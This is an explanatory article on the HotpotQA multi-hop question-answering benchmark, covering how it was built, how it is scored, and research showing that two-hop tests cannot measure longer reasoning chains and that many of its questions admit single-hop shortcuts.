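# Why two-hop question-answering benchmarks such as HotpotQA cannot test longer reasoning chains

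## What are multi-hop questions, and how was HotpotQA made?

In question answering, a natural language processing task, a system receives a question in ordinary words, often with some text to read, and returns the answer. Many of the early large datasets for this task contained questions that a reader could answer from a single passage, often from a single sentence. A multi-hop question requires the reader to combine information from one passage with information from another.

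Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write the 112,779 questions about Wikipedia articles in *HotpotQA*. Nearly all the questions were meant to be multi-hop. Researchers commonly treat success on such datasets as evidence of reasoning. For instance, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, recommend multi-hop question answering as a benchmark for an agent's ability to reason in several steps. How well HotpotQA tests this ability depends on what its questions contain, and therefore on how the crowd workers wrote them.

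### A worked example

In the first example in the HotpotQA paper, the task is to name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the band's album *Apple*.

The question comes with the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles. The first describes Mother Love Bone, whose frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before *Apple* was due out. The second describes *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the band Malfunkshun, released after the death of the band's lead singer, also Andrew Wood. The answer is Malfunkshun.

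Wood is the *bridge entity*, the person, place or thing that links one hop to the next without being named in the question. HotpotQA also records the *supporting facts*, the sentences on which the answer rests. Here there are five out of eight sentences, two about the album and three about the band. A reader might be able to answer the question from the album's paragraph alone, since it includes a remark in brackets that Wood was later in Mother Love Bone.

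### Hops and inference steps

A *hop* is a move from one document or fact to the next one the reader needs. An inference is smaller. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a single step that yields one conclusion, possibly an intermediate one, from some premises. The example has two hops but at least three inferences. The reader concludes that the member who died was Wood, then that Wood sang for Malfunkshun, then (from the word "later") that Malfunkshun came first.

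Researchers define a hop in different ways. Mavi and colleagues point out that the word is ambiguous, because people who work with long documents also use it for a move between two sections of one text. They define a hop using a set of supporting passages *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, with *k* greater than 1, which together entail the answer. In order, the passages form a reasoning chain, *p*₁ → *p*₂ → … → *p*ₖ → answer, and each arrow is a hop. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, needed a definition that people could apply by hand, because their annotators had struggled to trace errors without a formal one. They count one hop for each different document from which a model takes evidence, however much it takes.

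*Reasoning depth*, or *k*, is the number of dependent steps needed to reach the answer. Depth equals the number of hops in a pure chain, where the reader needs the result from each passage to use the next. The two differ when the reader can take the passages in any order.

### How the authors built the dataset

Yang and colleagues took the English Wikipedia as of 1 October 2017 and built a directed graph from the hyperlinks in every article's first paragraph. An edge (*a*, *b*) means that the first paragraph of article *a* links to article *b*. They used these links because a link usually reflects some relation between the two subjects, and because first paragraphs contain many facts that one can ask about.

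The graph identified pairs of linked paragraphs, which are easier to write multi-hop questions about than arbitrary sets. In pilot studies, workers received arbitrary sets of paragraphs, and for most sets they could not think of a sensible question that needed every paragraph. HotpotQA gives the example "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, and then find his date of birth.

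Some links are unsuitable for multi-hop questions. Many articles link to countries but have little else in common with them, and workers found it hard to write about technical subjects such as the internet protocol IPv4. The researchers therefore sampled linked pairs from each of 591 categories of popular pages and checked by hand whether someone could write a multi-hop question about them. They kept the categories where this was usually possible, and the pages in those categories are the permitted bridge pages.

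For each question, a program picked a bridge page *b* at random, then picked a random link to it from an article *a*. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the opening paragraphs of *a* and *b* and had to write a question that required both.

The number of paragraphs a question can draw on is limited before the worker starts writing. The program picks one edge of the graph, which gives two paragraphs, and the worker sees only those two. A careless worker can write a question that needs only one of them, but no worker has a third to build on. Yang and colleagues describe multi-hop reasoning as reasoning with information from *more than one* document, but their procedure allows at most two.

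About a quarter of the time, the program asked for a *comparison question* instead. For these, the authors had compiled 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and the program drew two entries from one list. The worker might then ask which of two basketball players had played for more teams. Some of these questions had to have a yes-or-no answer, because a question that asks which of two things fits a description can sometimes be answered from one article. In the paper's example, the article on Iron Maiden is enough to tell whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC comes from the UK, but the reader needs both bands' articles to tell whether they come from the same country. Here too, the program fixed the number of documents at two beforehand.

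Finally, for both types, the worker marked the sentences that determine the answer. These are the supporting facts.

### What the collection contains

HotpotQA sorts its questions by difficulty. First, a few questions were sampled from each of the most productive workers, who together wrote more than 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed just one paragraph to answer, all of that worker's questions went into *train-easy*, a training set of 18,089 mostly single-hop questions. A question-answering model was then trained on the remaining questions, and the 60% it answered correctly and with confidence became *train-medium* (56,814 questions). The rest were divided at random into *train-hard* (15,661), a development set and two test sets (7,405 each).

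"Hard" therefore means that a question was hard for a good model of 2018, not that it needs a longer reasoning chain. In a manual check, 93.3% of the train-medium questions were multi-hop, compared with 92.0% of those in the development set. The two sets differed most clearly in their mix of question types.

For that mix they classified 100 questions from the development and test sets, so that each percentage point below is one question.

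| What the reader has to do | Share | Example, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a bridge entity, then look up a fact about it | 42% | For which team does the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play? |
| Compare two entities | 27% | Do the bands LostAlone and Guster have equally many members? |
| Find the entity that has two given properties | 15% | Which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra"? |
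| Work out a property of one entity through a bridge entity | 6% | Which city is home to Marine Air Control Group 28? |
| Combine more than two supporting facts in some other way | 2% | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave an electronics chain its name? |
| Read only one paragraph | 6% | |
| Nothing (the question has no answer in the text) | 2% | |

The sample is small, so the 42% could be off by ten points in either direction. Still, in 48 of the 100 questions the reader goes through a bridge entity, so the second look-up depends on the first. In another 42, the comparison and two-property questions, the reader can start from either article. This fits a later measurement in *DocHop-QA* (Park, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025), which reports 2.0 hops per question for HotpotQA but, by its own measure, an average of only 1.42 sub-questions per question. An average that low means that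 many of the questions do not break down into even two sub-questions.

### Settings and scores

HotpotQA has two settings. In the *distractor* setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the paragraphs the worker saw, and the other eight are *distractors*, passages the answer does not depend on. HotpotQA selects the distractors with a standard search method that ranks paragraphs by the distinctive words and word pairs they share with the question. In the *full-wiki* setting, the system receives only the question and has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million in total.

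Two scores measure the answers. *Exact match* (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *P* is the fraction of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, and *R* is the fraction of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the reference is "Malfunkshun" and the system returns "rock band Malfunkshun", then *P* is 1/3, *R* is 1, and F1 is 0.5, while the exact match is 0. Before scoring, a program removes differences such as capital letters and punctuation. The evaluator in *TRACE* (2026), a method for training search agents, still follows the conventions of HotpotQA and its single-passage predecessor SQuAD for this step.

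HotpotQA also has a joint score. Its *P* is the *P* for the answer times the *P* for the supporting sentences, its *R* is calculated the same way, and the score is the F1 of these two products. A system that gives the right answer but finds three of five supporting sentences, and no wrong ones, gets a joint F1 of 0.75.

HotpotQA's 2018 baseline reached an answer F1 of 58.99 in the distractor setting and 34.40 in the full-wiki setting on the test sets. Crowd workers scored 91.40 on a sample of 1,000 questions. On the development set, the baseline's F1 for bridge questions fell from 59.09 in the distractor setting to 30.42 in the full-wiki setting, but for comparison questions it fell only from 55.05 to 50.70. A comparison question usually includes the names of both subjects, so a search engine can find them. A bridge question typically leaves one out, and much of the difficulty lies in finding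 the second article.

### Present use and original aims

Researchers still use HotpotQA to train and test models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained search agents (language models that send their own queries to a search engine before they answer) on its training questions and tested them on its validation questions and three other multi-hop sets. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) combines HotpotQA with the single-hop Natural Questions in a training set of 169,615 samples. Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026), in *UIBK-Embedding*, fine-tuned a search model on a collection that includes HotpotQA and reported how well the model finds the right passages for HotpotQA's questions.

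The 2018 baseline picked out a stretch of text as its answer. Many current models first write out intermediate steps, called *written reasoning* or chain of thought, which researchers can inspect along with the answer. Yadav and colleagues had six models answer questions from three datasets and counted the hops in their written reasoning. HotpotQA had the highest concentration of answers in which the model visited more documents than it needed, though the final answers were mostly right. The researchers attribute this to dense paragraphs and distractors.

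Besides getting people to combine documents, Yang and colleagues had two main aims. The first was to collect varied questions. Earlier multi-hop datasets such as QAngaroo took their questions from knowledge bases, databases that store facts under a fixed list of relations, which limits what one can ask. HotpotQA's workers had no such list, and their answers varied widely. A sample of 100 included 30 people, 13 groups or organisations, 10 places, 9 dates, 8 numbers and 8 works of art, with the rest spread over other types.

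The second aim was explanation, and the results were more mixed. Training on the supporting facts raised the baseline's F1 on the development set only slightly, from 56.19 to 58.28. The model reached 66.98 when given only the supporting sentences, so the marks do pick out useful text. But people do not fully agree on which sentences to mark. One worker's answer and full set of sentences exactly matched another's only 52.30% of the time, even when compared with the closest of several references. Neither aim required chains of different lengths, and there was no attempt to collect any.

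## Why can a two-hop test not show how a model handles longer chains?

As the depth *k* of a question increases, a model's accuracy might fall slowly, fall quickly, or stay level and then drop. A dataset whose questions all have the same depth measures accuracy at only one value of *k*, which is consistent with all of these patterns.

HotpotQA measures performance at *k* = 2 hops. None of its training or test sets goes beyond two hops, so when a model is trained on one and tested on another, the test chains are never longer than the training chains. Splitting the questions by topic or type would not change this. Some questions need only one paragraph, so a researcher could use them to measure performance at *k* = 1, but that would not show how the model handles longer chains.

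### Three models with the same score

Imagine three models that each answer 81% of two-hop questions correctly.

The *steady* model gets each step right 90% of the time, whatever happened at the other steps. It scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on two-hop questions and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, on ten-hop questions.

The *shortcut* model gets 60% of two-hop questions right without making both hops, perhaps because the text mentions only one person and the question asks for a person. It reasons through the other 40% and gets each step right 72.5% of the time, which adds 0.4 × 0.725² ≈ 0.21, for a total score of about 81%. If longer questions offer no shortcuts, the model has to get every step right, and it scores 0.725¹⁰, or about 4%, at ten hops.

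The two-step model has learned a fixed routine of finding a linking entity, looking up one fact about it and stopping, so it fails on questions that need three or more hops.

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| Shortcut | 81% | 38% | 20% | 4% |
| Two-step | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These models are invented, but researchers have produced similar ones. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two small language models trained on the same nested arithmetic problems. One was given all the working so far, and the other only the subproblem it was solving. On problems no longer than those in training, both scored between 99.6% and 100%. When the working ran up to a quarter longer than in training, the model with the restricted view scored 99.3% and the other 79.0%. At two to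 two and a half times the training length, the restricted model scored 98.6% and the other 10.6%. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the scores at the training lengths.

The same study also tested a deliberate shortcut, with training problems arranged so that a number visible in the working always matched the final answer. The model that could see all the working scored 100% while this held. When the link was broken, it scored 7.0% and gave the planted number in 92.7% of cases.

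In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on puzzles in which each step replaces every character of a short string according to a fixed table. Models that had practised only one and two steps stayed accurate at those depths but failed completely at three, even after further training with GRPO, a method that rewards correct answers. A two-hop limit can also be a design choice. *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) describes a system that stops at two hops on HotpotQA, but notes that the number could be raised for other datasets.

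### Step accuracy and the horizon

The steady model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, so its accuracy on a chain of *k* steps is *p*ᵏ.

One can turn this around and ask at what depth the accuracy falls to some level *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives the *horizon*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and rounds the result up to a whole step. For the steady model and a success rate of 50%, ln(0.5)/ln(0.9) is about 6.6, so its accuracy drops below 50% at the seventh step.

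The horizon grows very fast as *p* approaches 1. A model with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of 69 steps, and one with 99.5% has a horizon of 139. On a two-hop test, they would score 98.0% and 99.0%. That difference would be hard to detect on HotpotQA, because even crowd workers fall well short of a perfect score.

A perfect two-hop score implies *p* = 1 and an unlimited horizon. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six AI labs, and all six got every two-hop question right when the evidence was not buried. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, then scored 92.6% at three hops, 76.5% at four and 66.7% at five. The samples are small. The two-hop score comes from 24 attempts, and a model that was right only 90% of the time would get all 24 right about once in twelve tries.

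The formula rests on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues state openly: step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and a model never corrects its own mistakes. A more general version drops the first of these. The probability of getting every step right is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each factor is the probability of getting that step right given that all the earlier ones were right. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies this product to multi-hop questions. A two-hop score, if there are no shortcuts, tells us *p*₁ × *p*₂. It puts no limit at all on *p*₃ or anything after it.

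A model's accuracy on each step can fall as a chain gets longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The researchers then edited the conversation history. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it was lower still when they planted errors. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason at length before they answer.

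*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also argues that *p*ᵏ is too optimistic, because one error corrupts the steps that follow it. But if one error already makes the answer wrong, later errors don't lower accuracy any further. For accuracy to fall faster than *p*ᵏ, per-step accuracy has to decline even when all the earlier steps are correct, and the result at turn 100 is better evidence of that.

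The formula can also underestimate accuracy on longer chains. Suppose a model gets every step right on 81% of questions and fails on the rest for a reason unrelated to depth, such as an unfamiliar topic. It will score 81% at both two hops and ten. Models can also recover from a mistake or guess correctly. In the tests by Chapra and colleagues, 14.5% of the correct answers followed working that contained a mistake.

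Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, so that it answers an *n*-hop question correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. A two-hop score cannot test this formula, because setting *p* to the square root of the score always gives an exact fit. A three-hop score could show that the formula is wrong. For example, if a model scores 81% on two-hop questions, *p* is 90% and the formula predicts 73% on three-hop questions.

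### New wording, new combinations and greater length

*Depth extrapolation* is success on chains longer than any seen in training. A model can be good at other kinds of generalisation without it.

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, separate several kinds of compositionality that earlier tests had mixed together. *Substitutivity* means that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the result. *Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts, so someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". *Productivity* concerns length. Linguists have long observed that a finite stock of words and rules can generate infinitely many sentences, and Hupkes and colleagues test productivity with sequences longer than those in training.

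The same division works for questions. Suppose a model has practised on questions about film directors' birthplaces and questions about towns' mayors. Rephrasing one of these questions tests whether the model can handle new wording. Asking for the mayor of a director's birthplace tests whether it can combine the two kinds of question. Asking which school that mayor's predecessor went to tests whether it can follow a longer chain. HotpotQA can test the first two abilities, and its varied language makes it rather good for this, but it cannot test the third.

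Much of the work on length goes back to SCAN, a dataset from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) in which a model translates simple commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When they trained networks on the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on the remaining 3,920, which need 24 to 48, the best network got 20.8% right. Part of the difficulty was stopping at the right point, since the score rose to 60.2% when the researchers supplied the correct output length.

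SCAN's length split does not test length alone, though. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice". That pattern alone takes 24 actions, so it never occurs in training. Most of the test therefore combines greater length with an unfamiliar combination of words. A longer output is also not the same as a deeper chain, because a model that repeats one action many times makes no new decisions. Training on short cases and testing on long ones is nevertheless also used for reasoning, for example in CLUTRR, a benchmark of short stories about family relations.

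Ni and colleagues test depth, string length, unfamiliar symbols and new combinations separately to avoid mixing them, and they keep the number of steps at two in the test of combinations. Models with no exposure to the new condition scored 0% on new combinations, so a test fixed at two steps can be hard to generalise to even though it does not measure depth.

### When the training depth is unknown

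The definition of depth extrapolation assumes that the training data has a longest chain. For a model trained only on HotpotQA, that chain has two hops. Large language models, however, begin with *pretraining* on enormous collections of text, which are likely to include mathematical proofs, legal arguments and computer programs. Such a model may have been trained on chains of many lengths, so answering a five-hop question doesn't show that it has gone beyond its training.

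The hardest objection to the argument against two-hop tests is that "longer than in training" may have no clear meaning for these models. If it has none, a ten-hop benchmark does not test depth extrapolation either.

Researchers acknowledge that it is hard to know which chain lengths a model saw in training. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, uses the term *assumed shift* for studies that assume, without checking, that their test data differ from the training data. Sometimes they cannot check because the training data are not public. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, describe the make-up of modern pretraining collections as "fundamentally unknown". Access to the data would not settle the question, since web pages are not labelled with a value of *k*. Inventing new names for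 the people and places in a question makes the facts unfamiliar, but the model may still have seen chains of that length.

The objection does not make a two-hop test sufficient, because the three models in the table differ at ten hops whatever their training contained. Asking a model comparable questions at each depth gives its accuracy-depth curve, even if its training data is secret. That curve is enough to show whether the model can manage six-hop questions of a certain kind.

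This method cannot show why the curve has its shape. A good score at eight hops might mean that the model applies a general procedure, or that it has practised on eight-hop chains. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), further training on depths 2 and 4 raised scores by 20 percentage points at depth 6 but only 7 at depth 8. Including depth 8 in the training largely closed the gap there. A tester who did not know which depths a model had trained on could easily mistake practice at a depth for the ability to extrapolate to it.

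Even a little practice may make it hard to tell whether a model has generalized to a kind of problem or was trained on it. When Ni and colleagues made a new combination of operations 2.5% of the pretraining data, accuracy on it rose from 0% to 75%. They tested combinations rather than depth, and their models were tiny. Still, if a few per cent can matter that much, a rough idea of what a large model has read is not enough to distinguish generalization from practice.

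The reason a model succeeds matters most when predicting its accuracy on chains longer than any tested. A model that applies a general procedure may keep working on longer chains, but one that relies on practice may fail on chains longer than those it trained on. Measuring accuracy up to ten hops therefore doesn't establish accuracy at twenty, just as a two-hop score doesn't establish accuracy at ten. Testing several lengths is still far more informative than testing only two hops, because several points can rule out many possible curves of accuracy against chain length.

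To identify the cause, researchers train models themselves. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 100 million parameters, very small by current standards, on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations and then tested them on up to 20. At 11 to 14 operations the models still found some correct solutions when allowed 128 attempts per problem, but at 15 to 20 they found almost none. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), training starts with single facts and two-hop questions, and three-hop questions are added only when the model reaches 95% on two-hop questions it has not seen. Training continues one hop at a time until the model can go no further, and every greater depth counts as extrapolation for that model. Both methods establish exactly where extrapolation begins, but only for small models and artificial tasks, so they do not show where it begins for a large commercial model.

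### What a two-hop score does show

Two hops are enough to make a reader combine documents, as Yang and colleagues intended. A two-hop test can also expose a failure to compose, where a model knows two facts but does not combine them. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered questions without writing out their reasoning or seeing supporting facts in the prompt. They got only 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions right, although they knew every fact involved.

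Testers can find that weakness without longer chains, but they need to check the single facts separately, as *ImplicitHop* does. Otherwise, a wrong answer may only mean that the model did not know one of the facts. The finding applies only under those conditions. When the prompt contained the facts, the same models scored at least 94% at up to three hops, though two of them fell to chance at six.

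Failure at two hops is therefore more informative than success. A longer chain of the same kind contains shorter ones, so a model that cannot manage two hops will rarely manage five. Scores do not always fall with each added hop. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that one model did slightly better at five hops than at four (85.7% against 82.3%), though scores generally fell as chains got longer.

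A two-hop test can also rank systems on two-hop tasks, which is useful because many practical questions need exactly two look-ups, but the ranking may not hold for longer chains. If the shortcut model could guess the answers to 65% of two-hop questions instead of 60%, it would score 83%, against the steady model's 81%. At ten hops it would still score 4%, against the steady model's 35%.

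## Do HotpotQA questions really require two hops?

Many HotpotQA questions do not require two hops. In a hand check of 100 questions sampled from the development and test sets, Yang and colleagues judged 92 to be multi-hop, but a system can sometimes answer a question in one step even if it is worded as two. A question's *nominal depth* is the number of hops its dataset's creators say it needs. A *shortcut* is a way to reach the right answer that skips at least one of those hops. Whether a shortcut exists depends on both the question and the text supplied with it, so most tests of HotpotQA keep the questions the same and change what the system can read.

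### Readers that see one paragraph or one sentence

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a reader that cannot combine paragraphs. It uses the language model BERT to process each of the ten paragraphs in the distractor setting separately, producing an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

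This reader got an F1 of 67.08, and the best published system at the time got 69.76. Many of the systems that scored between them had components designed for multi-hop reasoning.

People can also answer many bridge questions with one paragraph missing. The same researchers gave graduate students 200 of these questions, each with the paragraph that contained the answer and the eight distractors, but without the other paragraph the question was written to require. The students scored 82.06, against 87.37 for a different group who saw all ten paragraphs.

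Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested models under a stricter limit. The models scored each sentence without seeing any other and had to pick one that contained the answer. The better model succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Picking the sentence is easier than giving the answer, and Chen and Durrett note that the figure may be too high because some sentences contain several plausible answers. Still, a model that reads each sentence in isolation cannot use a bridge entity from another article.

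### How the shortcuts work

To find out why one paragraph is so often enough, Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had distractors too weak to rule out a shortcut, 26 contained a redundant condition, and 8 were not multi-hop questions at all. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

**Entity-type matching** works when the text contains only one thing of the kind the question asks for. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The intended route goes from the reserve to the bonobo and then to its old name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one paragraph describes an animal, and the others are about reserves, islands and a French commune, so a reader can ignore the reserve. Min and colleagues also cut every question down to five words, starting from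 the question word. Their single-paragraph reader still scored 52.13, although most of the shortened questions had lost the details that identify the answer.

**Redundant facts** are conditions that a reader can ignore and still find the answer. Another question asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has one founder, so a reader can answer without the shipbuilding fact, and better distractors cannot make the second hop necessary.

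Word overlap lets a system match a question directly to the sentence containing the answer. Chen and Durrett give the example of a question that asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The bridge entity is the Oberoi Group, which one sentence describes as a hotel company "with its head office in Delhi". That sentence shares so many words with the question that a system can find it without learning how the family and the group are connected. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found shortcuts of this sort in 26 of 50 bridge questions they sampled.

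A model can answer some questions by **recalling its training data**, without reading any text. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the questions without any paragraphs. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced exactly the reference answer for 41% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 69% when it had the text. Every model got at least 26%. Without the text, GPT-4o also got 35% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a later dataset drawn from Wikipedia, and 27% on MuSiQue, which joins single-hop questions into chains of two to four hops.

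A model that answers correctly without the text may have memorised the question. It may also have learned both facts, which come from Wikipedia, and combined them from memory, which is two-hop reasoning of a kind. A second test is harder to explain as reasoning from memory. Fang and colleagues reworded questions to contradict the originals, left the text unchanged, and allowed the models to reply that they did not know. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o did so for 18%.

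Comparison questions are more likely to need both articles. Min and colleagues sorted them by rule and found that 45% always need both and 17% need only one. For another 36%, the number needed depends on the text. For example, if the question is whether two things are both magazines, one article is enough when it shows that the first is not. On the questions that need or may need both articles, the single-paragraph reader did little better than chance.

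Comparison questions make up about 21% of the development set. Combining the two sets of figures gives an estimate that between 31% and 38% of the questions needed both paragraphs in the distractor setting. The estimate is rough because the bridge figure is based on 100 questions, but it is far below 92%.

### Adding misleading documents

If weak distractors allow a third of the bridge questions to be answered in one hop, stronger distractors should help. Min and colleagues took the 50 best search results for each question and chose the eight that their own reader rated most likely to contain the answer. The reader's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. After they retrained it on questions with distractors chosen the same way, its F1 recovered to 60.10 while it still read one paragraph at a time, so there were evidently other cues to learn.

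Jiang and Bansal used a program to make distractors tailored to each question. One question leads from the singer Sachin Warrier to his former employer, Tata Consultancy Services, and on to the city of its headquarters, Mumbai. None of the original distractors mentions a headquarters, so a model can find the answer from that word alone. The program copied the Tata paragraph, changed "Mumbai" to "Delhi" and gave the company a random name taken from another article's title. The copy fits the question's wording as well as the real paragraph does, but it has no link to Warrier. The program also added the real article with the borrowed title, so that a model could not spot the fakes by their unfamiliar titles. The researchers checked 50 cases and found none where the fake answer was also valid.

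A standard reader's exact match fell from 42.32 to 26.67 on these questions. In 96.3% of the questions it newly got wrong, its answer included text from a planted document. Training on planted documents raised the score to 37.65. A model with two reading steps, also trained on the bridge entities and supporting facts, scored 46.87, close to its 47.08 on the ordinary questions.

That last result suggests that models learn these shortcuts because the training data reward them, and that a model can learn to do without this one. But a few questions cannot be made to require two hops. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* names both the director and the producers.

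### Measuring disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph readers show that a model can score well without two hops, but not how much of an ordinary model's score comes from doing so. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) set out to measure this.

Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model is meant to find the year, 1947, and then the country that became independent that year, India. But if the text mentions only one country gaining independence, a model can answer "India" without using the year. It can even mark both supporting facts correctly, because it can find the sentence about the Cold War separately. Trivedi and colleagues call this *disconnected reasoning*, or DiRe.

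A model can be tested for disconnected reasoning by asking it the same question twice, each time without one of the two supporting paragraphs, and keeping the answer it is more confident about. The model never sees both facts together, so it cannot have connected them in the text. Any correct answers it still gives are counted as disconnected reasoning.

XLNet, a large language model of the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Subtracting the disconnected part left only 17.5 points, about as many as for the much simpler 2018 baseline. Most of the apparent progress between the two models had come from better use of shortcuts. To check the method, the researchers tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, and nearly all of its score counted as disconnected, as expected.

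The test extends to longer chains. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split *n* supporting facts into two incomplete parts, and success on any of these splits counts. Two facts have only one such split and four facts have seven, so a longer chain gives a model more ways to succeed without connecting all the facts.

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, reached a similar result by a different method. They split HotpotQA questions into sub-questions and found that several leading systems got many of these wrong even when they had answered the full question correctly.

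Trivedi and colleagues also changed the dataset by adding copies of each question with a supporting paragraph missing. A model got credit only if it identified which copies lacked the necessary evidence. They trained XLNet specifically to score by disconnected reasoning, and it reached 59.8 on the original questions but 40.7 on the new version.

### Evidence that the second paragraph matters

The evidence is mixed. In *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained and tested readers on HotpotQA's non-comparison questions. Some readers received only the paragraph with the answer, and others received both supporting paragraphs in the order of the chain.

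The existing readers scored only slightly higher with the chain than with the answer paragraph alone. HotpotQA's baseline went from 70.00 to 70.75 and BERT from 77.86 to 79.15. The researchers then added a component that matches the answer paragraph against both the question and the earlier paragraph, which raised the scores to 74.26 and 80.77, about 3 to 4 points above those for the single paragraph. The gain disappeared when they gave the altered baseline the answer paragraph twice instead of the chain, so it came from the earlier paragraph and not from the larger model.

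A difference of three or four points is modest, but the design probably understates how much the chain matters. The first hop in a bridge question mainly identifies the right second article. Readers in the one-paragraph condition already had that article, so they only had to find the answer.

The full-wiki setting supports the same view. Ten paragraphs may mention only one actress who held a government post, but Wikipedia has many. Min and colleagues' reader scored only 38.40 there, against 48.87 for the best system, partly because the search method often missed the right paragraphs. With 500 search results the reader scored 39.12, and adding the two correct paragraphs raised this to 53.12. Reading one paragraph at a time was therefore enough for about half the available score, even among hundreds of distractors.

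### The REALHOP audit

Apart from the recall tests, all of these studies used models from 2020 or earlier. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in three current models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. It gave each model a question with its full text, then repeated the question with the evidence for each hop deleted in turn. For HotpotQA, this meant deleting the supporting sentences from one of the two articles at a time.

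Their measure is the *Behavioral Necessity Rate* (BNR). Among the questions that a model gets right with the full text, it is how often deleting the evidence for one hop makes the model fail:

BNR = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* / *h*)

Here *N* is the number of questions the model got right with the full text. For each of them, *h* is the number of hops tested and *f* is the number of deletions after which the answer was wrong. Suppose a model gets two questions right. One has two hops, and the model answers wrongly after each deletion, which gives 2/2. The other has four hops, and the model answers wrongly after only one deletion, which gives 1/4. The BNR is the average, 62.5%. Averaging within each question first gives long and short chains equal weight.

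A model might also fail simply because the text has a gap. To control for this, Tao and colleagues deleted a similar amount of text that the answer did not depend on.

| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, control deletion | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
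| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

The figures are averages over the three models, on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other datasets. On HotpotQA, models that had answered correctly still did so after about five in six deletions. The three models had similar BNRs, between 15.6% and 17.2%. The control deletions made almost no difference on the three standard datasets, so the failures there came from losing the evidence.

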